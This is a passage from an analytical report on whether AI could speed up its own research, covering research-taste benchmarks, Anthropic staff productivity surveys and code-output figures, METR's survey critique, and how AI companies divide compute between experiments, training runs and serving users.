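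One side experiment bears more directly on whether thinking can replace compute. Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle, and it started writing down numerical predictions before each run and setting conditions for stopping a run early. Its compute efficiency rose 1.38-fold (interval 0.86 to 2.18), while the total cost of an attempt rose by 53%. The interval includes 1, which would mean no improvement, but efficiency also rose at each of the lower settings as the model did more thinking. One would expect this pattern if research labor can partly replace chips.

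Research taste may not keep improving at this pace. A researcher who could predict an experiment's result would not need to run it, but models are getting better at predicting results only slowly. In the roughly two and a half years since GPT-4 Turbo, they have closed about half of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend they won't close 90% of it until October 2030. Better taste also doesn't shorten the experiments that researchers still have to run.

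### How each side reads the tests

Skeptics see a gap between AI's performance on work that a program can check and its performance on other work. AI systems can keep improving a score for days, but they do poorly when they have to decide what would count as an answer, or when they should throw out a week's work. On this view, it is unsurprising that they succeed on TasteVal but fail at writing a conference paper, and more progress on benchmarks won't close the gap. AI would speed up the checkable parts of research until the other parts limited the overall pace.

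AI-written papers have passed peer review. One of three manuscripts from the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, and the company Intology reported an acceptance at a main conference. Kirgis and colleagues question how much such results show, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and because the outcome of review depends heavily on chance for many papers. They cite an experiment in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions. The results implied that a rerun would reject about half of the accepted papers.

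Proponents emphasize the trend. GPT-4 scored 0.03 on TasteVal and Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, about 85 times as much, in a little over three years. Hiding the goal roughly halved the multiplier, but at the recent pace models would make up that loss in three months, provided they improve as fast on vague goals as on clear ones. The two models tested fell by similar proportions, which is slight evidence that they do. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, yet call recent progress exceptionally fast. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

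One piece of the skeptics' evidence is now out of date. Kirgis and colleagues cited an Epoch test in which leading models did not improve at a complex board game after 30 attempts. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 now improve substantially over ten attempts. This is relevant because learning from failed attempts is one of the things the agents in the conference study did badly, although a board game isn't research.

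Company demonstrations look more impressive than the controlled tests. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna, using a prompt that The Decoder reported was fairly underspecified. Sol scored 15% on Epoch's test of inventing a post-training method. The two results are compatible because applying known methods is easier than finding a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

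The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much of AI progress requires new ideas. If most of it comes from many small, measurable improvements, the abilities measured by TasteVal could produce large gains through the feedback loop. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. A planned benchmark from OpenRSI would let agents use up to about 20,000 H100-hours per run, about 500 times TasteVal's limit, but would still score them with fixed, automatic checks. It could show whether taste carries over to larger experiments, but it wouldn't test the skeptics' main objection.

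## Staff surveys and work records from AI companies

A software-only intelligence explosion depends on how much new AI models add to the output of researchers at the leading AI companies, who often use them months before anyone else can. Trials of outside programmers can't measure this effect. The companies have published surveys in which staff estimate their own gains, counts of the code staff produce, and ratings of how much of the work AI does. Most of these figures come from Anthropic.

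### Four meanings of uplift

A company that reports a fourfold productivity gain from AI could mean several different things. In his Redwood Research essay on Anthropic's survey, Greenblatt lists four:

- **Serial labor acceleration:** how much faster all the staff would have to work, in everything they do, to make up for losing AI.
- **Parallel labor acceleration:** how many times larger the company would have to be, with new people as skilled and well informed as the current staff, to make up for losing AI.
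- **Current work acceleration:** how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- **Share of work done by AI:** for example, the fraction of lines of code that AI wrote.

The same working week can produce very different values for the share of code written by AI, work acceleration, serial acceleration and parallel acceleration. Suppose a researcher spends 30 of her 40 hours planning, reading and talking to colleagues, none of which AI speeds up. In the other ten hours, AI writes practically all of her code, which would have taken her 50 hours by hand. All her work that week would have taken 80 hours without AI, so her work acceleration is 2. But 30 of those 80 hours would have gone into a dashboard that adds nothing to the research and that she would never have built by hand. Without the dashboard, she did 50 hours' worth of useful work in 40 hours, a serial acceleration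 of 1.25. Her parallel acceleration, the equivalent increase in the number of researchers, would be somewhat higher, because adding people helps less than having the same people work faster.

Companies often publish the share of code that AI writes, but it is the least informative of the four. If AI writes 90 of every 100 lines, the total amount of code may have grown tenfold or not at all. Suppose it hasn't grown, and that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If handing over 90% of the code required no effort, the same work would take 55% as long, and the researcher would be 1.8 times as productive. If prompting and checking take a third as long as writing the code by hand, the gain falls to about 1.4 times. The researcher would be ten times as productive only if coding were the whole job and prompting and checking took no time.

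### What staff reported

In a 2025 survey, engineers and researchers at Anthropic said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive as a result. By early 2026, 16 employees who had used Opus 4.6 estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%, or about 2.5 times the output. The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview comes from its system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks that Anthropic published in April. The answers varied widely, and the figure is their geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very large answers.

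METR describes the Mythos survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later gave more detail about what appears to be the same poll. In March 2026, 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". The median estimate was about four times as much.

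If respondents followed that condition, they left out work like the dashboard. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys tend to include such work, which would make their answers closer to current work acceleration. The question also asked about output, not its value to the company. Anthropic expects the true gain in March was "somewhat lower", partly because METR found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

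When people have checked large claims about AI's contribution against the actual work, they have found less than was claimed. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. Anthropic looked into each one and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic only followed up positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that staff had missed. METR examined seven respondents to its own survey who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

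Forecasters have used the surveys anyway. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) focuses more on how fast the estimates rise than on how high they are. It subtracts 1 from the uplift, so that zero means no help, and measures how quickly the result doubles. Anthropic's surveys went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the result grew from 0.25 to 3, which is more than three doublings. The update argues that exaggeration does not change this trend unless the exaggeration has been growing.

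This argument works if staff exaggerate the remainder (their speed multiplier minus 1) by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate the whole multiplier. Developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of 1.5. Dividing both survey figures by 1.5 turns the earlier one into 0.83, which is a slowdown, so no doubling time can be calculated. METR's survey also suggests a slower trend. Its median respondent estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, so the remainder doubled about every seven months. Kokotajlo assumes a doubling time of five months, a current coding uplift of 2, and an uplift of 20 by the time AI can take over a company's coding. AI would reach that point in May 2028 on his assumptions, or in early 2029 with a doubling time of seven months.

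### METR's review of an Anthropic survey

In May 2026, METR published a critique of a different Anthropic survey, which was probably biased in the opposite direction. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on this survey to argue that the model was not close to automating research.

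METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey:

- The lowest probability on offer was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.
- The introduction told staff that the company would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. One heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
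- Five respondents initially chose a higher answer than the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, which could have put pressure on them to lower their estimates. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.
- Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

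METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but it relied heavily on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. It also objected to treating full automation as the only danger, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction.

These criticisms do not directly apply to the fourfold figure, which came from another question and a larger group. Staff may overstate how much AI helps them while understating how close it is to replacing them. The Mythos card also reported a survey of 18 people about replacement. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on its tools. Staff said its weaknesses included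 research taste, checking its own results, and managing vague, week-long tasks. Most of these employees did not consider the model a substitute for a colleague, even if it did quadruple their output.

### How much code staff produce

Companies can count the code their engineers produce instead of relying on what staff remember or imagine. *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged lines. That share is conservative, because Anthropic's tracing method can miss lines Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

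Anthropic published higher figures in a securities filing before its stock market listing. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September and that code per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

| Period | Claude's share of code | Code per engineer per day, relative to 2024 or earlier |
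|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | low single digits | about 1 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | more than half, by Kwa's account | 2.5 |
| First quarter of 2026 | not given | 5.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | over 80% (May) | 8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | over 90% (September) | over 45 |

Between the last two rows, Claude's share rose by roughly ten percentage points while code per engineer grew more than fivefold. Either engineers' work changed abruptly over the summer, or the filing counts code or engineers differently. Either way, the share would have been a poor guide to the change in output.

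An increase in code does not necessarily mean an equal increase in research. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Some of the new code does jobs that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Compared with the time people would need to do the same work without AI, that is a huge speedup. But no one was going to spend four years on it, so the gain is only what the fixes are worth to the company.

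Changes in who writes code could also distort average output per engineer. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, partly rule this out by following the same employees over time. The employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, but the tools were not randomly assigned, so some of the increase could have other causes, such as growing experience.

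### From eight times the code to twice the research

In July 2026, before the filing, Kwa argued that the eightfold figure implies a serial labor acceleration above 2 for Anthropic's researchers, even if AI helps them only with code. He treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, discussing and running experiments. In the simplest version, a Cobb-Douglas function,

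uplift = M^β

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.83.

Kwa found that, surprisingly, the answer hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. The elasticity in the next table describes substitution between code and a researcher's other work. It is separate from σ, which describes substitution between labor and compute.

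| Elasticity between code and other work | Implied speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time coding once it becomes fast, so they could have produced eight times the code only if coding had become extremely fast. That would also have freed up a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup would explain the same output. The two effects almost cancel out. Kwa also uses the table to rule out elasticities below about 0.5, since he doubts that coding is more than 23 times as fast or that staff spend less than 17% of their time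 on it.

The cancellation is a coincidence that happens only when M is close to e², or about 7.4. If M is 45, as in the filing, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.7 with an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 with an elasticity of 1, and 12 with an elasticity of 2. Kwa's method therefore gives a narrow range for spring 2026 but a much wider one for the following quarter.

His argument also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. He considers several ways this could be false:

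- **AI helps most with unimportant code.** If it speeds up important code much less, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- **AI writes longer code for the same job.** Kwa's rough central estimate from METR's 2025 trial is 1.83 times as many lines. With that correction as well, the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that length explains much of the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of the code when output was only 2.5 times the old level.
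- **Much of the new code is barely useful.** Staff at METR produce a lot of code that they would never write by hand, such as a tool for drawing the links between a project's tasks.
- **Researchers spend their time badly.** The formulas assume that people write extra code only when it is the best way to advance their research. They may also do it because working with AI is fun.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, thinks these problems could add up. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the increase in useful code is closer to 2.5 times. The simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Anthropic's codebase also contains commercial products, and better products don't necessarily speed up research.

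Kwa's best guess is about 2.5. He thinks the objections would have to be very large to bring the figure below 2. AI presumably helps with other work too, and if it made that work 1.3 times as fast, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

The formula also provides a check on the other estimates. For Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 to be right, useful code output must have risen to only 2.4 times the old level, so about 70% of the code in the eightfold figure would add nothing. That is possible, but it is a harsher discount than Rush's. The staff's estimate was a fourfold uplift, but code output in the quarter of the survey was 5.8 times the old level, which explains an uplift of only 2.4. To get to 4, AI would also have had to make all other work about 2.8 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own view in April that the acceleration was mostly in engineering and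 not in research judgment.

### The work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated the result on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

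In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none was fully autonomous. IT之家 gives Claude's lead share as under 1% in February, while Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives it as 1% in March.

The 26% is a share of work, so a speedup can't be calculated from it alone. Suppose it is weighted by how much time the work used to take people, and that supervising that work now takes no time. If nothing else got faster, staff would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as productive. Speedups in the collaborative work could add a great deal to that, or very little.

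The rapid rise is also hard to interpret because the scale has only a few steps. If many kinds of work were just below the level that counts as leading, a modest improvement in models could have moved them all to that level in a few months. Claude produced the ratings, so any tendency to overrate its own role would affect the whole index.

Other records show how much AI labor Anthropic uses. Reuters reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Wilmers and colleagues found that agents that staff used interactively worked six hours for every hour employees worked. But an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of an employee's, and someone has to act on the results. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and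 colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much the company gets out of its agents. If so, more agents would add little until people trusted them enough to stop reading most of the output.

That trust depends on judgment, which Anthropic has also tried to measure from work records. It selected 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Models were getting better at catching mistakes, but they were still far from able to replace a researcher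 who was on the right track.

### From staff output to the pace of progress

Even an exact figure for serial labor acceleration would not show how much faster AI was improving. A fourfold acceleration makes AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. The table applies the formula to the competing estimates, using each of the three labor exponents he considers plausible.

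| Serial labor acceleration | Overall pace, exponent 0.3 | Overall pace, exponent 0.55 | Overall pace, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 (Anthropic staff) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Needed to double the pace | 21 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

The staff's estimate would already have meant a doubled pace in spring 2026 under the highest exponent, and a speedup of about a third under the lowest. A better survey cannot narrow that range, because the exponent depends on how much research needs compute as well as labor.

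Anthropic said that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about ten times the uplift it observed, which implies roughly what exponent it assumed. If the fourfold figure is a serial labor acceleration and software accounts for two-thirds of progress, an uplift of 40 doubles the pace only if the exponent is about 0.25, which is below the lowest value Greenblatt finds plausible. He also notes that in the AI Futures Model, a doubling would take an acceleration of about 8, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.44. Kwa puts the requirement at about 3.5, but he counts only software research, while Anthropic's threshold covers all progress in AI abilities.

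A low exponent supports the skeptics' argument that compute limits research, and Anthropic's estimate implies that the limit is severe. But the company has never published the calculation, and Greenblatt is unsure whether its survey measured serial labor acceleration. If staff were instead reporting the acceleration of their current work, the true uplift was lower, and the implied exponent would be different.

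The conversion also leaves out growth in compute. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, this would speed up software research by a factor of about 1.6 each year with no change in labor. A company's research could therefore accelerate sharply even if AI assistance caused only part of the increase.

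## How AI companies divide their compute

Whether a shortage of chips would slow automated research depends on how much compute research already uses and how much more a company could give it. AI companies use their chips mainly for experiments, for the final training runs that produce their models, and for serving users. In the growth model, only the compute used for experiments counts as an input to research alongside labor. Companies rarely publish what they spend on experiments, so outsiders have estimated it from leaked budgets and, since early 2026, from the filings companies make before going public.

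### OpenAI's 2024 budget

The best-known breakdown is Epoch AI's reconstruction of OpenAI's 2024 spending. Epoch used a budget that OpenAI had shown investors that September and journalists had obtained. It listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models, here mostly for users) and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI had spread over "multiple years". Epoch guessed that the period was two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then combined training and research into $5 billion of R&D compute, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company separated the two.

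Epoch estimated the cost of final training runs separately. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, it multiplied the likely number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price of a chip ($1.50 to $3). The low values give about $130 million, and the high values about $1.2 billion. Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4.5 and the other models OpenAI released was roughly $500 million in total. Final runs therefore took about 7% of OpenAI's compute budget, serving users about 26%, and the rest of R&D about two-thirds.

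Besides tests of new ideas, that last portion includes practice runs before a big training run, the production of artificial training data, and models that OpenAI trained but never released.

The 26% figure also depends on how costs are counted. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years, the users' share would be 23%. The budget leaves out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. If those cost $1 billion, for example, users' share of all the compute behind OpenAI's models would be about 36%.

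### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those amounts with their own estimates of what the companies' final training runs cost. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but this is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the experiments for those models from the R&D total.

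Epoch AI based its 2025 estimate for Anthropic on leaked figures. It counted $4.1 billion of training costs as R&D compute and estimated inference at about $2.7 billion from a gross margin of 40%, which means that serving customers cost 60% of revenue. Anthropic's later filing makes the total of about $6.8 billion plausible. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, the company spent $4.381 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025. To reach the total, it would have had to spend about $2.4 billion in the last quarter, and it spent about $3.4 billion in the following quarter.

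Anthropic's IPO filing is the best source for 2026. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to R&D and that less than a third, by estimate, went to serving customers. In the third quarter alone, Anthropic spent more than in the first half.

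OpenAI's recent budgets are less certain. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for R&D compute in 2025. It separately reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which puts the 2025 total near $17 billion. Leaked accounts give this figure some support. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion and that close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Some of those payments may not have been for compute, and OpenAI may also have bought compute from other suppliers.

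| Company | Period | Category | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | R&D compute | $5 billion | Estimated from a leaked budget |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Final training runs | about $0.5 billion | Estimated |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Serving users | $1.8 billion | Leaked, partly a projection |
| OpenAI | 2025 | R&D compute | about $9 billion | Projected |
| OpenAI | 2025 | All compute | about $17 billion | Estimated from the 2026 commitment |
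| OpenAI | 2026 | All compute | about $50 billion | Reported commitment |
| Anthropic | 2025 | R&D compute | $4.1 billion | Leaked |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Serving users | about $2.7 billion | Estimated from a leaked margin |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | All compute and infrastructure | $8.945 billion | Disclosed |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | Serving users | less than about $3 billion | Estimated |
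| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | All compute and infrastructure | $9.863 billion | Disclosed |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | R&D compute | $141 million | Disclosed |
| MiniMax | Models released in 2025 | Final training runs | 22.6% of R&D compute | Estimated |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | R&D compute | $216 million | Disclosed, outside suppliers only |
| Z.ai | Models released October 2024 to September 2025 | Final training runs | 12.3% of R&D compute | Estimated |

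### What counts as research compute

In the table, only Epoch's estimates separate final training runs from the rest of R&D, and no figure isolates the compute used for experiments. These uses are hard to separate partly because companies can classify the same computation by what the chips do or by what the result is for.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of compute that fits more than one category. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Producing the attempts takes a lot of chip time and is the same operation as answering a user. It therefore counts as inference if compute is sorted by operation, but as training if it is sorted by purpose, or as an experiment if the run was only a trial. A company that shifts its effort from learning on large bodies of text to reinforcement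 learning could report a big change in its split without doing any more or less research. The same is true of artificial training data, which models also produce by inference.

AI systems that do research make the categories even harder to separate, because they run on the same chips as the experiments they design. The computing costs of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 internal agents, for example, belong to R&D, but in the growth model the agents count as labor. If a company doubled its R&D compute and used all of the increase to run more agents, its experiment compute would not grow.

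Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic spent nearly six times as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter as the $1.711 billion it spent on personnel. As agents take over work from employees, spending on labor moves from the payroll to the compute bill. The ratio of compute spending to personnel spending then rises even if experiments are no more important than before, which would distort any estimate of r that uses spending shares as weights.

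Spending is also an unreliable measure of compute because prices vary. Anthropic's compute bill rose by about 78% from the second quarter to the third. About half of the third-quarter bill was for short-term capacity, which the company said cost "significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. If short-term capacity cost 50% more, and Anthropic had used none in the second quarter, its compute grew by only about 48%.

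Experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs. Denain and Wu explain that chips sit idle between experiments, and that some jobs fail or need debugging. Suppose a company spends 90% of its R&D compute budget on experiments and 10% on final runs, and that experiments use 15% of a chip's peak speed while final runs use 30%. Final runs would then account for about 18% of the arithmetic. The dollar share is arguably the better measure for judging how scarce compute is, because a chip that sits idle while a researcher fixes a bug is still unavailable to anyone else.

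Timing is a smaller problem. Companies pay for a model's development before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later. A final training run that finished early or late could be counted in the wrong year. And because Denain and Wu count only released models, they would count the cost of a powerful model that a company finished but kept for internal use as spending on exploration.

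### Two readings of a large experiment share

Despite these problems, it is fairly safe to say that final runs take a small part of R&D compute. This holds for all three companies in Denain and Wu's comparison, even though OpenAI's R&D compute budget was more than 20 times that of either Chinese company. But skeptics and proponents of a software-only intelligence explosion can both use this result to support their views.

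A skeptic can argue that companies would not spend billions on experiments if they could get the same knowledge by thinking harder. OpenAI employed some of the world's best researchers in 2024 and still spent about nine dollars on exploration and other R&D for each dollar it spent on final training runs. On this view, experiments limit progress, and extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

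Evidence from companies behind the frontier could support this reading. Denain and Wu reason that followers can learn from the leaders which ideas work, so they should need fewer experiments and be able to use a larger share of their compute for final training runs. MiniMax's share fits that prediction, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. If followers did turn out to need far fewer experiments, it would suggest that the leaders' experiments produced knowledge that was much harder to discover than to copy, and AI researchers at the frontier would have no one to copy it from.

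A proponent can argue that better researchers could use a large amount of this compute more productively. Some of it is lost to failed jobs and idle chips, which better engineering could reduce. Some goes to experiments that a researcher with better taste would have skipped or stopped early. If better choices made each experiment as useful as two are now, software research would go about 37% faster with no new chips, using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for how research speed scales with compute.

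Choosing better experiments speeds up progress by the same percentage regardless of the share of compute a company uses for experiments. Doubling the value of every experiment has the same effect on the pace whether that share is 20% or 60%. A large share mainly shows that there is a lot of spending to save, but it doesn't show how much of that spending is wasted.

A budget share also describes only the present mix of labor and compute. A company that spends sensibly will hire staff and rent chips until the last dollar spent on each helps equally, whether labor can replace compute easily or only with great difficulty. One year's split is therefore consistent with a high or low σ. Skeptics and proponents disagree about what happens when labor becomes a thousand times as abundant, and no company has had that much labor.

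A breakdown of compute by experiment size would be more informative. If most of the experiment budget goes to a few runs close in size to the final one, then the skeptics are right that near-frontier experiments are the ones that matter, or at least the companies believe so. If it goes to thousands of small runs, the companies evidently think they can learn from those. Denain and Wu mention experiments "at various scales" but give no figures for how much compute each scale uses.

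### Moving compute from users to experiments

A company that can't get more chips can still run more experiments by moving some of the compute that serves its users to research. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for experiments, 10 for final training runs and 30 for users. If it moves half of the users' share, 15 units, to experiments, experiment compute rises from 60 to 75, a 25% increase.

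With an exponent of 0.45 on compute and the same amount of labor,

(75/60)^0.45 = 1.25^0.45 ≈ 1.11

so software research goes about 11% faster. Greenblatt's wider range for the labor exponent, 0.3 to 0.7, implies compute exponents from 0.7 down to 0.3 and a speedup of between 17% and 7%. If software accounts for two-thirds of AI progress, as Greenblatt assumes, an 11% speedup in software research adds about 7% to the overall pace.

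Moving all 30 units from users to experiments would raise experiment compute by 50% and speed up software research by about 20%. This one-time gain is the most the company could get from reallocation unless it also shrank its final runs. A company with the opposite split, 30 units for experiments and 60 for users, could double its experiment compute by moving half of the users' share, which would speed up research by 37%. A large experiment share therefore suggests that a company has less left to gain from reallocation.

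If compute is a tight bottleneck, as skeptics argue, the company would have a stronger reason to cut off users and reallocate their compute. Once research has reached the ceiling in Davidson's formula, which rises in proportion to experiment compute, moving the 15 units speeds up research by the full 25%, but no more.

Anthropic would also lose money if halving the compute for customers halved its revenue. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its compute bill, so half that revenue would not cover the bill. The company could raise prices to recover some of the loss, or draw on its reserves. Sacra estimates that Anthropic has $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, which would cover a shortfall of that size for years.

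Companies have had little need to take compute away from their users while they could buy more chips. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. If Anthropic's compute grew as fast as its spending, fourfold a year, the company would have 25% more compute for every use in about two months. Reallocation would matter much more during a real shortage of chips. Anyone using such a shortage to test the software loop would first have to subtract the effect of the chips that companies had taken from their users.

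### Changes that would favor each side

Lambert predicted in 2025 that if the feedback loop was weak, the share of compute used for research would fall relative to the share used to serve users. The figures available so far suggest that research's share fell at OpenAI and rose at Anthropic. At OpenAI, R&D took about 74% of compute in 2024 and, if the projection and the estimated total are both right, about 54% in 2025. At Anthropic, R&D took about 60% in 2025 and perhaps more than two-thirds in the first half of 2026.

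Neither change is reliable. The OpenAI figures for 2025 come from separate reports. The Anthropic figures imply that spending on compute to serve customers fell from 60 cents to less than 19 cents per dollar of revenue. Some of that fall could be real, since the cost of running a model of a given ability drops quickly and Anthropic may have charged more relative to its costs. But the leaked margin and the filing may be based on different definitions of the cost of serving customers, for instance with the cost of free Claude users counted differently.

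Even if measured accurately, a rise in the share of compute used for research could have several causes. Companies may find research more rewarding, as proponents would expect, or they may have enough investor money to postpone earning revenue. Each discovery may also need more experiments than the last. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the share with the speed of software progress. The evidence would favor skeptics if progress slowed while the research share grew, and proponents if progress kept accelerating while experiment compute stayed flat. The evidence for the proponents would be stronger if research staff had hardly grown either.

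How companies divide compute between experiments and the AI researchers that design them would be a more direct test. As models become cheaper to run, an hour of AI thinking becomes cheaper relative to a large experiment. By the same reasoning as in Whitfill and Wu's study of staff and chips, the AI researchers' share of spending should then grow if σ is above 1 and shrink if σ is below 1.

Suppose the 60 units in the example consist of 50 for experiments and 10 for AI researchers, and that the compute needed for AI thinking then falls tenfold relative to the compute needed for experiments. The company would cut the AI researchers' share from 10 units to about 5 if σ were 0.7, close to the manufacturing estimate, and raise it to about 17 if σ were 1.3. A clear trend in that share would show whether σ is above or below 1, provided that experiments really had come to need more compute relative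 to AI thinking. Davidson would question that condition, because efficient software also reduces the compute needed for an experiment on a model of a given ability. The test also needs a period in which AI does most of the research, since otherwise its share will grow just because it is replacing people. No company has published how much compute it uses for experiments and for AI researchers, which is one reason for the proposals to require disclosure.

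The split between experiments and final training runs is a weaker guide. The final runs' share would rise if researchers ran out of ideas worth testing and simply trained larger models, but it could also rise if AI got better at choosing experiments and companies needed fewer of them for each new model. In a 2025 case that went the other way, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though its projected R&D compute nearly doubled. Epoch attributes the smaller run partly to competition, which left OpenAI little time to scale up the later stages of training, so the case is weak evidence about how scarce experiments were.

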